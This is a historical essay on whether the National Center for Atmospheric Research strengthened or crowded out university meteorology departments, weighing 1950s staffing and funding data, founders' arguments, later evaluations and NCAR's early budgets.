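# Did the National Center for Atmospheric Research strengthen or crowd out university atmospheric science departments?

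## American meteorology before 1960 and the plan for a national center

The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), founded in 1960, is a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, that studies weather, climate, and the physics and chemistry of the air. The US government funds it through the National Science Foundation (NSF), which also gives research grants to university scientists. A nonprofit consortium of universities, the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), manages it. According to Physics Today's *What the National Center for Atmospheric Research means to the atmospheric sciences* (2026), the center has about 800 employees, a supercomputer and two research aircraft, and it gives its weather and climate computer models to anyone who wants them.

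The chairmen of university meteorology departments planned the center and promised that it would strengthen departments like theirs. Critics feared that it would take the departments' staff and grants. The center's future is now in doubt. A White House official said in December 2025 that the administration wanted to end the center's climate work and move its other functions elsewhere, and by August 2026 opponents had filed a second federal lawsuit to prevent a shutdown, as Heltzell reported in *Environmental group sues over plan to shutter NCAR* (2026).

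### The field in the 1950s

Before about 1960 the field was called meteorology, and most meteorologists worked for the government. The best head count comes from a Committee on Meteorology that Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, appointed in 1956. Its interim report of January 1958 appears as an appendix to the University Committee on Atmospheric Research's *Preliminary Plans for a National Institute for Atmospheric Research* (1959), which those involved came to call the Blue Book. The Committee on Meteorology counted 2,464 meteorologists in the civil service, 2,327 in the military, 347 in industry and 135 in colleges and universities. About nine in ten of them worked for the government and one in forty for a college or university. These rough figures come mostly from an NSF survey of 1953–54, and the committee thought the true total was closer to 7,000 than to the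 5,300 it could count.

The same survey let the committee compare education across the sciences:

| Field | Doctorate (%) | No bachelor's degree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomers | 65.2 | 2.7 |
| Psychologists | 55.0 | 0.1 |
| Physicists | 51.1 | 1.7 |
| Chemists | 47.8 | 1.5 |
| Biologists | 46.6 | 0.1 |
| Mathematicians | 42.4 | 0.6 |
| Geologists | 16.6 | 3.0 |
| Meteorologists | 8.0 | 24.1 |

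Some of this gap exists because the survey counted as meteorologists people with little formal training whom the Weather Bureau and the armed forces employed as professional forecasters. But meteorology still ranks last when people without degrees are excluded from every field. Its share with doctorates rises to only about 10.5 percent, compared with 17 percent for geologists.

During the Second World War, the armed services trained thousands of weather officers, about a fifth of whom stayed in the field. By the mid-1950s a third of all meteorologists were aged 35 to 39, and too few younger people were entering the field. Seven universities offered a doctorate in meteorology, and four more let students specialize in it while taking a doctorate in another science. The country's universities produced an average of 10 PhDs a year in 1953–57, when the department chairmen thought the field needed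 50 to 60.

Many departments told the Academy's committee that they could take 50 to 100 percent more students in their existing buildings. They lacked applicants, because undergraduates in physics and mathematics either overlooked meteorology or thought of it as routine weather forecasting. NSF had granted roughly 900 fellowships in six years, and six of them went to meteorologists.

The chairmen estimated that the United States had about 300 atmospheric scientists with doctorates, around half of them on university staffs. Universities had empty places for students and very few professors to teach them, so a new laboratory could plausibly help with the shortage of students while making the shortage of professors worse.

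Funding was also scarce and unreliable. The 17 universities that did most of the basic research together received about $3.5 million a year for it. Around 90 percent of their federal funds came from the Defense Department, usually in contracts of a year or less. When the government capped its spending in the fall of 1957, many of those contracts ended.

Still, the field was growing before NCAR existed. Lewis (2010), in a history of the meteorology program at the University of Oklahoma, counts twelve new American departments between the end of the war and the late 1950s.

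### From committee report to contract

Six of the nine members of the Academy's committee came from sciences other than meteorology, among them the physicist Edward Teller. In its interim report, the committee asked for an immediate increase of 50 to 100 percent in support for basic research at the universities. It also asked for a National Institute of Atmospheric Research, which a corporation of universities would run and which would have the aircraft and the large computer that no department could afford. The committee deliberately put university research first, and the Blue Book repeats that everything it proposes for the institute assumes stronger university programs.

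Department heads met in New York within the week and endorsed both requests. Hallgren (1974), in *The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research and the National Center for Atmospheric Research*, a history that UCAR's trustees commissioned, records that they approved the institute while accepting that it might at first draw staff away from the universities. At the end of February 1958 the chairmen formed the University Committee on Atmospheric Research, with Henry Houghton of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology at its head. (Its initials were also UCAR, a standing trap for anyone reading the early papers.)

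This University Committee set out to reach its own conclusions and found it striking that they matched the Academy's almost exactly. Only one person belonged to both committees, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because a representative of the Academy's committee attended every meeting of the chairmen. Thomas Malone, a member of the Academy's committee, also went on to direct the chairmen's planning staff.

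That staff held 17 small conferences with more than 150 scientists in the autumn of 1958, and in February 1959 Houghton sent the Blue Book to NSF. The plan called for 108 scientists, about half from the atmospheric sciences and the rest from physics, chemistry, mathematics and engineering. Roughly half the center's staff would be visitors on leave from other institutions. The budget would reach $14 million to $15 million a year by 1965, about four times what the 17 leading universities together were getting for atmospheric research when the planning began.

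Houghton and his colleagues incorporated UCAR in Delaware on 16 March 1959, but the federal government took more than a year to give it an institute to manage. The House Appropriations Committee removed the institute from NSF's budget in May, and the Senate restored it in June. In September the National Science Board, which governs NSF, authorized a contract of at most $500,000 for a small planning staff. According to Hallgren, the Board had reservations about building a central facility at all when the effort could go into expanding research at the universities.

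UCAR's trustees rewrote the proposal to put research programs ahead of large facilities. They also renamed the institute a "University Center", hoping the Board would accept the idea more readily. The name "National Center" came later. UCAR's *Postwar pioneers* (2010) gives a different reason for dropping the original name, which is that NIAR spells "rain" backwards. In April 1960 the trustees chose Walter Orr Roberts, who ran the High Altitude Observatory in Boulder, as the first director. NSF and UCAR signed the contract on 20 June 1960.

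### A federal laboratory under university management

NCAR is a federally funded research and development center, which means that the US government pays for it and an outside organization runs it. There are 41 such centers, including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages. The consortium that runs NCAR had 14 member universities in 1960 and has 129 members now.

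Scientists in a government laboratory work for an agency and its mission. The planners had this contrast in mind. Scientists from government laboratories kept telling them that problems of immediate operational use had to come first there, and that basic research suffered as a result. Under UCAR's first bylaws, each member university appointed two trustees, one scientist and one administrator. The trustees chose the director, who needed their executive committee's approval to hire scientists. NSF still kept a good deal of power. It supplied nearly all the money and insisted on owning the Boulder site, although the trustees wanted to own it.

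This arrangement put people from the departments on the board of the organization that might harm them, so they could object early and with some force. But the board represented only fourteen universities, and in October 1959 its executive committee recommended holding membership at that number for the time being. Departments outside the group could use the center's facilities but had no vote on its policy. The trustees' satisfaction with NCAR, then or later, is therefore not neutral evidence of its effect on everyone else.

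### What would count as crowding out

In economics, crowding out happens when one activity displaces another that would otherwise have gone ahead. For NCAR, it would mean that university departments had fewer people, less money or less research than they would have had without the center. NCAR could also have increased any of the three.

A department loses someone when the center hires a professor who would have stayed, or a new PhD whom the department would have hired. The field can also gain, as when the center brings in a chemist who would never otherwise have worked on the atmosphere, or when a visitor goes home with new skills. The planned staff of 108 scientists was large for so small a field. If half of them had come from university staffs, the departments would have lost about a third of their roughly 150 researchers with doctorates. That is a worst case, since many would have been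 visitors and others would have come from government laboratories, but it explains why people worried.

Money spent on NCAR was a loss to university departments only if they would otherwise have received it. Such a loss could come from NSF, which funds both NCAR and university grants, or from other agencies. In July 1958 Houghton wrote to the Commerce and Defense Departments that enthusiasm for the institute might lead agencies to relax their support for existing university programs, and that it would be a mistake to leave the whole burden to NSF. Both replied with friendly assurances, but neither named a sum. If the Defense Department had quietly cut its university contracts because a national center now existed, universities would have lost money because of NCAR, but NSF's accounts would not show it.

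Research is the hardest of the three to assess. A center displaces research when it takes over a problem that university scientists would have worked on and leaves them to use the results. It adds research when it does what no department could do, such as flying a fleet of instrumented aircraft, or when it supplies tools that let a small department attempt larger projects. A department that has stopped building its own instruments or models might have more professors and grants than before, so a count of staff and dollars would not show the change.

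Growth in the departments and in the number of doctorates after 1960 can't settle the question by itself, because NCAR was only one of several developments in the field at about that time. The first American weather satellite went up on 1 April 1960, the same month the trustees chose Roberts. The historian Kristine Harper, whom Richard Anthes quotes at length in the UCAR essay, credits computer forecasting, which began in 1950, with giving meteorology its place in the universities and its rapid increase in research money.

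The Academy's committee asked for both more university money and an institute in the same report. In the summer of 1958, two years before it signed the contract with UCAR, NSF announced that it would expand its support of atmospheric research at universities, and it appointed a program director for the purpose. The departments' growth during the 1960s could therefore have come from the grants, with NCAR contributing little or even slowing it.

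Growth does not rule out crowding out, either. Suppose a department had 8 professors in 1960 and 14 in 1970. If it would have had 18 without NCAR, the center cost it four, even though the department nearly doubled in size. If it would have had 11, the center gained it three. The visible record is identical in the two cases. What separates them is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the departments if NCAR had not existed, and the test is a subtraction:

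effect of NCAR = what the departments had with NCAR − what they would have had without it

A negative answer means that the center crowded out university departments. The answer may also change over time, with losses in the first few years, while the center was hiring, and gains later. The department heads accepted roughly that bargain in New York.

Nobody can observe how university departments would have developed without NCAR. One can only estimate it by tracing individual people and funding, by extending the trend from before 1960, or by looking at sciences that grew in the same years without a similar center. The answer also depends on what would have happened to the money. It might have gone to university meteorologists, as some on the National Science Board seem to have preferred. It might equally have gone to another science, or Congress might never have approved it.

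In the 1959 budget fight, the line for the institute was only $500,000, but Hallgren reports that NSF had said it could add funds from other parts of its budget only if Congress kept the line. This suggests that the extra money, at least, would have competed mainly with other fields, because very little of what NSF funded was meteorology.

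## The case that NCAR strengthened the departments

The University Committee on Atmospheric Research set out the case in its First Progress Report of June 1958 and repeated the core of it in the Blue Book eight months later. It gave four reasons for an institute:

1. The atmosphere is a global system, and research on it had to reach a comparable scale.
2. Work on that scale needs equipment and technical help that a single university can't properly provide.
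3. The problems are hard enough to need the best people from several sciences working together, in greater numbers than a department could hold.
4. An institute could keep research and education together "without unbalancing the university programs".

Scale, equipment and a mix of sciences are reasons to build a large institute, whatever its effect on universities. Only the clause about unbalancing concerns departments. The chairmen meant that a university that took on one of the big problems alone would damage its own teaching. The clause is easy to misread as a broader promise that the institute would not harm departments.

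Their example of cloud physics shows why. To study how water condenses, freezes and falls, scientists needed a fleet of aircraft, radar on the ground and in the air, and special laboratories. Existing instruments were so unreliable that a large program to develop better ones would have to come first. The Blue Book proposed a flight facility with nine aircraft and a staff of 35. A meteorology department that tried to run it would have spent more of its effort on operating aircraft than on teaching students.

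Walter Orr Roberts, NCAR's first director, remembered the idea in much the same form almost thirty years later. In the American Meteorological Society's *Interview of Walter Orr Roberts* (1987), he recalled working out three goals for the center with Randal Robertson of NSF. It should do good science with resident and visiting scientists, work with universities and agencies to plan attacks on the largest problems, and provide facilities that would be too big or too "dislocating" for one university. The center, now called NSF NCAR, still lists protecting departments from imbalance among its founding purposes.

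If the chairmen were right, without NCAR the big projects would have gone undone or would have unbalanced any department that attempted them. But Hallgren records that the National Science Board, which had doubts about a central laboratory, preferred instead a small group that would coordinate research and manage facilities. The worry about unbalancing departments is a good argument for shared aircraft. It doesn't by itself justify a large resident staff of scientists, and hiring that staff would put NCAR in competition with departments for professors.

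### The committee's answer to its own question

The chairmen asked whether an institute would weaken the universities by competing for funds and personnel. The Blue Book refers readers to the First Progress Report for a full discussion, but no section of that report addresses the question directly. Readers have to infer the answer from remarks on university research, manpower and the institute.

The chairmen wanted an extra $1.5 million to $2 million a year for university research immediately, and about double the existing support within three to five years. The universities estimated that this doubling meant about $7.4 million a year, on contracts of at least three years. The Blue Book adds that the institute should not become a channel for federal research money to the universities. That arrangement would have required departments to apply to a competitor for their grants.

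The institute and the departments might still compete, but this shows that competition need not hurt if both budgets rise. The chairmen knew how much depended on that condition. In his letter to the Commerce and Defense Departments, Houghton added that the universities would hesitate to sponsor a national center if they had real reason to fear cuts to their own programs.

The First Progress Report argued that universities could at least double their output of PhDs without much new staff or space, and that most of the institute's scientists would be there temporarily, on leave from elsewhere. It also conceded that the participating universities were "prepared to make initial sacrifices" to get the institute started, but it did not quantify those sacrifices or say when they would end.

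Some of the planners were more worried in private. Hallgren reports that in April 1958 Houghton and Morris Neiburger of UCLA objected to a forecast of 300 people at the institute within five years, because hiring that many would strip the universities of professional meteorologists. Horace Byers of the University of Chicago cut the figure to 200 and pointed out that many of them would be engineers, technicians and computer staff. Ten months later the Blue Book's figure was 550 people, 108 of them scientists.

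The Blue Book argued that there would be enough scientists to staff the institute and to replace those it hired. The institute would need 25 to 30 permanent scientists from the field by 1965, and at ten doctorates a year the universities would produce about twice that many in six years. The new PhDs were meant to replace the more experienced people the institute hired. But the committee behind the Blue Book had written in June 1958 that ten doctorates a year were too few even to replace normal losses. There would therefore be enough scientists only if the field grew and produced more doctorates each year.

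### How a center might enlarge the field

The Academy's Committee on Meteorology argued in its interim report that more money for existing departments would have its full effect only if the field could also draw on the far larger supply of people in physics, chemistry and mathematics. It expected the institute to act as a "magnet" for them.

The institute could immediately offer careers in atmospheric research to people who were not meteorologists. The Blue Book's plan for the chemistry division has places for 19 scientists, including photochemists and isotope specialists, and only three of them are meteorologists by title. Hiring a chemist would not take a professor away from a meteorology department. The loss to physics, chemistry and mathematics would be small, since together they would have to supply only 25 to 30 permanent staff over six years.

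The chairmen blamed the shortage of students partly on a lack of attractive careers, and expected a national institute to draw in undergraduates by dramatizing the field. Departments had empty places, so more applicants would soon lead to more doctorates, and some of the new PhDs would become professors. The institute's data would also give departments new research problems small enough for them to manage. The Blue Book mentions physical science majors who had already switched to meteorology because of the prospect of such an institute, but doesn't say how many.

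However, the departments' losses would come first. The institute would be hiring from its first year, but by the chairmen's own estimate it takes three to five years after a bachelor's degree to train a research scientist.

The chairmen were also recruiting students in ways that did not require a laboratory. The Sloan Foundation paid for ten graduate fellowships of $4,000 a year, which drew 59 applicants in the first round. The American Meteorological Society planned to send lecturers to more than a hundred campuses, and the University of Chicago ran a four-week summer workshop for 30 science undergraduates. These programs deserve some of the credit for any movement of physics students into atmospheric science in the 1960s.

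### Congress and the universities' control

A national institute also gave politicians something to vote for. The planners acted on this idea more than they wrote about it. At their annual conference in May 1958, the state governors unanimously called for more atmospheric research and endorsed the institute in the same resolution. In June 1959, Houghton testified to a Senate subcommittee and asked for money for the institute and other atmospheric research together. Roberts later defended the name "National Center" on similar grounds, arguing that it showed the center served the country as well as the universities.

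Supporters can point to a sixfold rise in the number of universities with grants in the field between 1958 and 1962, a finding by the historian George Mazuzan that Physics Today cites. The count starts two years before NCAR existed, so the center can't have caused all of the rise. The campaign for NCAR, the Academy's separate request for university money, and the fear of falling behind Soviet science, which the Blue Book also appeals to, may each have contributed.

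The last part of the argument is that the universities controlled the center and could correct it if it began to hurt them. Two episodes in Hallgren suggest the control was real. In March 1960 the trustees complained that NSF's draft contract reduced UCAR to an advisory role, and by April NSF had removed most of the terms they disliked. In the same weeks UCAR's executive committee decided that some of Roberts's views were incompatible with its philosophy. Before recommending him as director, it sent a delegation to find out whether he would change them.

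The delegation's agreement with Roberts is less reassuring for departments. Houghton, Byers and Richard Kassander of the University of Arizona settled with him on a strong central laboratory with its own research programs and a permanent staff. They rejected a center that merely provided facilities for universities, although everyone agreed that university research needed encouragement. In 1958 the chairmen had wanted most of the scientists to be temporary. So the universities' representatives used their control to approve the kind of center most likely to try to hire their professors.

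Roberts recalled that his main task with Philip Thompson, his associate director, was to make NCAR attractive to first-rate scientists. Anyone who thinks NCAR strengthened the departments has to believe either that most of these scientists would come from outside the departments, or that they would help the departments more in Boulder than on a campus.

The universities did not all describe the plan in the same way. When twelve of them announced their support in October 1958, Chicago's chancellor, Lawrence Kimpton, wrote that the institute should "augment rather than to supplant" university research. Eric Walker, the president of Pennsylvania State University, praised the plan as an effort to "supplant individual effort with cooperative effort". Walker probably meant cooperation among universities, but a nervous department head could have taken him to mean that the institute would replace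 departments' own research.

### Who made the case

The early supporters soon held office in the organization they had proposed. Houghton became the first chairman of UCAR's board, Byers its vice-chairman, and Malone, research director of the Travelers Insurance Companies, a trustee. John Calhoun, another early participant, remembered the three as the people who knew the background and answered questions by going back to the Blue Book (interview in the oral-history archive of NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency, 2021). Byers recalled in 1987 that UCAR's formation "was met with skepticism" (UCAR, *A center is born*, 2010).

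Richard Anthes made this case in 2010, when he was president of UCAR. In his account, American meteorology came out of the war with a few fragmented departments, and a university-run national center was a farsighted answer. He had developed a weather model with students and colleagues at Penn State and NCAR, and had worked in NCAR's and UCAR's administration since the mid-1980s. Clifford Jacobs, a former NSF program director, told Physics Today that everybody in the field feels some ownership of NCAR. Grantome, a database of federal grants, lists him as the program officer for NSF's 1987–93 agreement with UCAR, worth $428.5 million.

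Almost all of these people led or funded the institutions they praised, which matters more for the later testimony than for the earlier. In 1958 Houghton and Byers spoke for departments that stood to lose staff, and had no center to defend. Anthes and Jacobs were judging a center they had given much of their careers to. They also knew it far better than most of its critics could, so their accounts are useful for understanding how it was meant to work, but much less useful for judging whether departments would have done better without it.

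### What the case predicts

The supporters' argument leads to four predictions, and the planners' own figures make some of them fairly exact.

| Prediction | What the planners expected | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Few lasting departures of faculty | Some early losses, with many visitors returning home | Professors leave for good and departments can't replace them |
| Rising grants beside a rising center | University research money grows from $3.5 million to about $7.4 million a year within three to five years | Grants stall, or other agencies withdraw, as NCAR grows |
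| New departments | No target | Fewer universities enter the field after 1960 than before |
| More doctorates | At least 20 a year from existing staff and facilities, against a need for 50 to 60 | Growth no faster than in similar sciences without a center |

The prediction about new departments is an inference from the theory. If a university can use the center's aircraft and computer, it can enter the field without buying its own.

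Growth in grants, departments or doctorates would support the case only a little, because it doesn't show what NCAR caused, but a lack of growth would hurt the case badly. The movement of people is a better test because supporters specifically expected NCAR to bring in recruits from other sciences and send trained scientists back to the universities. According to UCAR, by 2010 close to 500 people had held one- or two-year appointments in NCAR's Advanced Study Program for graduate students and new PhDs, and more than 100 of them were serving as university faculty. It is unknown how many would have become professors anyway.

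## The case that NCAR drew strength away from the departments

Readers have to piece together the critics' case from minutes, letters and interviews, because several critics joined UCAR and argued within it.

### Doubts among the founders

Hallgren records only one objection to the institute at the January 1958 conference in New York, from Columbus Iselin of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, who thought it unwise to push ahead at that time. Iselin isn't on the list of 21 people present, so he probably sent in his statement.

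Hallgren doesn't give Iselin's reasons for objecting, and they may have had little to do with meteorology departments. In April Horace Byers cited Iselin's concerns when he warned Henry Houghton to expect hostility from the Academy's oceanography committee. But Iselin had already agreed to put the plan before that committee, and by September a Woods Hole scientist, William von Arx, was on the planning staff. Iselin's objection seems to have been about timing, and there is little sign that he kept it up.

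P. Stewart Macaulay, the provost of Johns Hopkins University, had "definite reservations" when Houghton invited 14 universities to form a corporation in June 1958. Hallgren doesn't say what they were, but Macaulay's later conduct suggests that he thought the center needed watching but didn't expect it to ruin his university's department. In January 1959 he and two colleagues insisted on holding the Blue Book back from the National Science Board for two months so that the universities could review it properly. He then sat on UCAR's first executive committee and helped negotiate the NSF contract.

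Robert Fleagle, a meteorologist at the University of Washington, remembered a more open dispute. In NCAR's *Interview of Professor Emeritus Robert G. Fleagle* (1990), he described a founding meeting at UCLA where some representatives wanted shared facilities and a conference center but did not want to create a competitor for federal funds and faculty. Houghton and Thomas Malone argued for a strong laboratory. Fleagle said they got it by accepting a rule that NCAR would not recruit directly from university faculties. He thought that most, but not all, of the universities would have agreed without the rule, and that NSF could not have backed a divided group.

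Fleagle dated the meeting to 1959, but Hallgren says the chairmen met at UCLA in February 1958, and her account of the meeting mentions no such rule. If the rule existed, it was loose. In October 1959 UCAR's trustees tried to hire James Van Allen, a physicist at the University of Iowa, as director. In 1961 department heads were complaining about NCAR's recruiting. In 1965 a UCAR committee led by Fleagle advised the center to look for scientific leaders anywhere, not just in universities. Still, if Fleagle is right, some founders were worried enough about losing professors to make protection against it a condition of their support.

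### The National Science Board's objection

The National Science Board, the only critic with the power to stop the center, would have preferred to expand research at the universities. In September 1959 it authorized a small staff, with a commitment to try to cover the group's expenses until 1965. But the Board did not have in mind a central research institute, or even a concentration of facilities in one place. Houghton, Malone and Werner Baum of Florida State University heard the same reservations from NSF's staff afterwards.

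In the American Meteorological Society's *Interview with Fred White* (1994), White and Earl Droessler, both former NSF officials, gave a warmer account of the decision. They described a meeting at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, where Paul Klopsteg of NSF gave a fine speech for the center and the Board voted to go ahead. Neither man attended, and they were speaking more than thirty years later, whereas Hallgren worked from UCAR's minutes of October 1959. The two accounts can be reconciled, since the Board did vote yes, but it approved something much smaller than the Blue Book's institute. Droessler also pointed out that the Board's chairman, Detlev Bronk, was also president of the Academy, whose committee had proposed the institute, so the Board had reservations even though its chairman was a well-informed supporter.

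UCAR's trustees generally felt that nothing fundamental had changed and that "aggressive action" would get them what they wanted. On 16 November they sent NSF the renamed proposal, which now put research first. After the talks with NSF, UCAR expected the small staff to begin research at a temporary location as well as plan.

This revision may have made things worse for the departments. The trustees had just given more weight to the research program, whose scientists might compete with professors in a way that shared aircraft and computers would not. UCAR's agreement with Walter Orr Roberts four months later kept that emphasis, and by the end of 1962 NCAR's Laboratory of Atmospheric Sciences had 14 research programs under way.

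NCAR's budget for fiscal 1965 was $7.8 million, about half of what the Blue Book had planned for that year. The center was smaller than its planners had asked for, but it was still the kind of center that the Board had questioned.

### Why a center might cost the departments

The argument about people starts from a piece of accounting:

scientists in departments = all trained scientists − those at NCAR − those employed elsewhere

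More money can't quickly increase the number of research scientists, because they take years to train. Higher salaries at first mostly move existing scientists from one employer to another. The number of atmospheric scientists with doctorates was growing by only about 3 percent a year, before subtracting deaths and retirements. The Blue Book proposed recruiting as many permanent scientists from within the field as about three years of new PhDs. Each one who worked at NCAR left the universities with one fewer scientist, unless that person came from a government laboratory or industry.

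Supporters answered that many of the staff would only be visiting. But if half of the 108 scientists were visitors, 54 people would always be away from their usual jobs, even if they were different people each year. A department with five professors can't easily cover for one who is away.

A head count also doesn't show how much one person can matter to a department. Droessler recalled that Van Allen turned down the directorship because he was building up the faculty and student program at Iowa, which was not even a member of UCAR. Had he accepted, Iowa would have lost the leader of its program, but he would have appeared in the statistics as one departing professor.

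This argument has a weakness. If the chairmen were right that departments could train many more PhDs with little new staff, losing a few professors would have hurt the departments' research more than it hurt their training of PhDs.

Whether NCAR took money from the universities depends on how NSF set its budget. Droessler ran NSF's program for atmospheric science and also argued with Roberts over NCAR's request every year, and White remembered battles over computers that lasted two or three years. The same officials were asking their superiors to fund both NCAR and the university grants. Each extra dollar for NCAR came out of those grants if the superiors had a fixed total in mind for atmospheric science, but not if they judged NCAR separately. Roberts favored relying on NSF alone for routine funding, partly because he thought a separate budget line would reduce competition with the universities.

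The last problem arises when a service center employs its own researchers. An organization that only runs aircraft has no stake in which scientist uses them. Once it employs scientists, they compete with professors for flight hours while working alongside the people who schedule the planes. Physics Today calls the competition for talent and federal money an "inherent tension" in NCAR's formation. NCAR responded by treating the universities as its main customer and taking on work that would be hard for any one of them, which could protect the departments only if NCAR kept to that approach.

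### The 1966 evaluation

UCAR created a Council of Members in 1964, with one scientist from each member university, and the council set up an Evaluation and Goals Committee to review NCAR. Fleagle led the committee at first, with colleagues from Arizona, Cornell, Chicago, Johns Hopkins and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The council approved the committee's 1965 proposal to put a third of NCAR's programs through NSF's anonymous review each year, with the center's scientists justifying their work as a professor would in a grant proposal.

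The finding that helps the critics most is the committee's conclusion, in its March 1966 report, that NCAR had been slow to develop programs beyond the capacity of individual universities. Such programs were the main reason for having a center. If NCAR was doing research that a department could have done, its money might have paid for the same research on a campus. Hallgren's description of the early years fits the committee's finding. At the end of 1962 the laboratory's programs leaned toward atmospheric chemistry and physical meteorology, and NCAR saw no serious imbalance, because the programs had grown out of the interests of the scientists it had hired.

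But the committee recommended the opposite of what the National Science Board had wanted. The committee said that NCAR's central objective should be "major research achievements" on crucial problems, and that the facilities division's primary responsibility was to support NCAR's own scientists. Taken literally, this would have put a professor's request for an aircraft behind one from an NCAR scientist. Roberts and several councilors objected that the original plan was to improve the whole field and respond to the universities' needs. The committee replied that NCAR would help universities most efficiently by setting high standards and running joint programs with them. The council accepted the report, and the trustees sent its sections to their committees and to NCAR's staff.

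It is odd that university scientists asked for this, but Fleagle's interview suggests that they worried more about a mediocre center than a strong rival. He believed that the rule against recruiting from faculties had held NCAR back for more than ten years. When he reviewed research budgets in Washington, the Bureau of the Budget and the President's science advisers doubted the quality of NCAR's work, and people kept asking why it couldn't recruit a stronger staff. The rule helped the departments keep their professors, but if Fleagle was right, it also meant that federal money went to a center that did weaker research than it might have done, and perhaps weaker than the departments could have done with the same money.

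By October 1962, about ten universities outside the original fourteen wanted to join UCAR. The committee that met some of their representatives reported feelings so strong that it advised against further delay, and UCAR began admitting new members in 1964. Some of these universities may have wanted a vote to protect themselves, but the committee also heard that membership carried prestige. Their eagerness to join is some evidence against the idea that departments saw NCAR mainly as a threat.

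### The reviews of the 1970s

Criticism of NCAR culminated in a review by a Joint Evaluation Committee set up by UCAR and NSF. According to the NCAR Archives' *Joint Evaluation Committee (JEC), 1970-1974*, the committee's report "severely criticized many aspects of NCAR's attitudes, management and organization" and required an immediate response. A file list in the NCAR Archives dates the report to November 1972 and the replies from UCAR's trustees to May 1973 and January 1974.

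Fleagle, who had opposed giving NSF a direct part in the review, led the group that reorganized NCAR. In October 1973 UCAR (1973) announced that Francis Bretherton, a professor at Johns Hopkins, would succeed Roberts as its president. UCAR thus took a scientist from one of its founding universities to help repair NCAR. By Fleagle's recollection, the rule against recruiting from faculties ended the same year.

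These events show that people close to NCAR were unhappy with how it was run and, in Fleagle's account, with the quality of its science, but not that departments had lost anything. Fleagle himself, after years of criticizing the center, called the charge that it had competed with universities for resources "a totally misstated objection". He was hardly neutral by then, since he had chaired UCAR's board from 1975 to 1977 and his interviewer, Droessler, was another former trustee. But he also said that some university representatives still felt in 1990 that NCAR should not compete openly for faculty.

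### Who makes the argument now

Few people make the full case against NCAR in public today. *Shutting Down NCAR Is Vindictive Governance* (Pielke, 2025) contains the clearest recent statement of the complaint, although Roger Pielke Jr. wants to keep the center. He writes that critics have often accused NCAR of competing unfairly with university researchers for scarce federal money. He thinks it should concentrate more on work that grants to university scientists could not accomplish, much like the work the 1966 committee had found lacking. Pielke also says he owes his whole career to NCAR. He worked there as an undergraduate, doctoral student, postdoctoral researcher and staff scientist before moving to the University of Colorado in 2001, so he is an example of the center supplying a university with staff.

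Pielke names no critics and doesn't explain what makes the competition unfair. One plausible complaint is that NCAR scientists already have a large institution's staff and computers when they bid for grants. They do seek outside money. Kevin Trenberth, a climate scientist at NCAR, told Physics Today that when his work outgrew the center's funding, he had to write proposals to NOAA, NASA and the Department of Energy.

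The threat to close NCAR has brought many university scientists to its defense. NSF announced a review of the center's structure in *Intent to restructure critical weather science infrastructure*. In a letter that UW–Madison (2026) published, faculty at a founding member of UCAR then told the agency that the center's resources had greatly benefited their teaching. Fourteen scientific societies, including the American Meteorological Society, also wrote to the White House and Congress. But scientists have good reason to keep smaller grievances to themselves while NCAR is under threat, and the departments have had more than sixty years to build their work around it. This support is good evidence that losing NCAR now would hurt the departments, but weaker evidence about what they lost in the 1960s.

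### What the critics' case predicts

The critics' argument leads to these expectations:

| Area | What the critics would expect | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Professors and new PhDs go to Boulder in the early 1960s, and departments struggle to replace them | Most recruits come from government laboratories, other sciences or abroad |
| Grants | University grants slow down when NCAR's budget rises sharply | Grants keep pace with NCAR's budget or outgrow it |
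| New departments | Universities delay new programs because they can't find professors | Programs open faster after 1960 than before |
| Doctorates | Output stalls for several years, then lags behind similar sciences | Output rises quickly and keeps up with similar sciences |
| Research | NCAR works on problems that departments could handle, and departments stop building their own tools | NCAR mostly does work that no department could do, and departments take on more ambitious projects |

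Both sides expected some professors to leave in the first few years, so a handful of departures would not settle the question. Critics would need to show large or lasting losses, most likely from the early 1960s, when the field had few new PhDs to replace anyone who left.

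## Whether NCAR's budget displaced university grants

Most of NCAR's budget probably didn't come from money that would otherwise have gone to university grants. Some of it may have, but NSF's published accounts aren't detailed enough to show how much.

The best evidence comes from comparing NCAR's budget with the funding increase that universities wanted. In 1958 the leading departments wanted their annual research funding to rise by $3.9 million, to about $7.4 million, within three to five years. By fiscal 1964 NCAR had a budget of $9 million. Even if NCAR had cost the departments that whole increase, they would have lost only 43 cents for each dollar the center received.

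The request came from the departments of 1958, and many more universities were seeking grants by 1964, so the amount requested isn't a firm ceiling. But NCAR could have displaced grants dollar for dollar only if the government would otherwise have given universities far more than they had requested.

### NCAR's budget by year

The figures below are in millions of dollars. The amounts received in 1962 and 1963 come from the National Science Foundation's *Financial Report for Fiscal Year 1962* (1962) and *Financial Report for Fiscal Year 1963* (1963), and the rest come from Hallgren.

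| Fiscal year | NCAR asked for | NCAR received |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 1963 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| 1964 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| 1965 | 24.9 | 7.8 |
| 1966 | – | 10.3 |
| 1967 | – | – |
| 1968 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| 1969 | 11.4 | 10.5 (spending limit) |
| 1970 | 14.3 | 11.1 (the budget NSF told NCAR to plan for) |
| 1971 | 30.6 | 15.2 (NSF's request to Congress) |

The Blue Book's target for NCAR's budget in 1965 was $14 million to $15 million a year. The budget didn't reach that level until fiscal 1971 at the earliest, and by then inflation had reduced its value. The worst cut came in 1965, when the center asked for $11.3 million for a large computer and $13.6 million for everything else. Officials immediately rejected the computer request and then gradually reduced the rest.

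Part of NCAR's budget increase in fiscal 1964 went to research that other agencies had been funding. The High Altitude Observatory, Roberts's old laboratory, had merged with UCAR at the end of 1961, bringing contracts from several agencies. By the start of fiscal 1964, NSF was paying for all of the observatory's regular operations.

A matching column for university grants would be more useful, but NSF's accounts combine atmospheric grants with those for physics, chemistry, mathematics, engineering and other fields in a single total. For the Defense Department and the Weather Bureau, Hallgren records only what officials expected in the spring of 1958:

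- The Defense Department planned to place about half of its atmospheric research money with universities. The Air Force's Geophysical Research Directorate and the Office of Naval Research thought the amount might be even less than before.
- Earl Droessler, who was then at the Defense Department, said that it had more money for meteorology and that its funds for basic atmospheric research were up by about 25 percent.
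- The Weather Bureau was asking Congress for an extra $10 million, nearly three times what the departments were getting, but it wanted the money for its own work with satellites, radar and aircraft.

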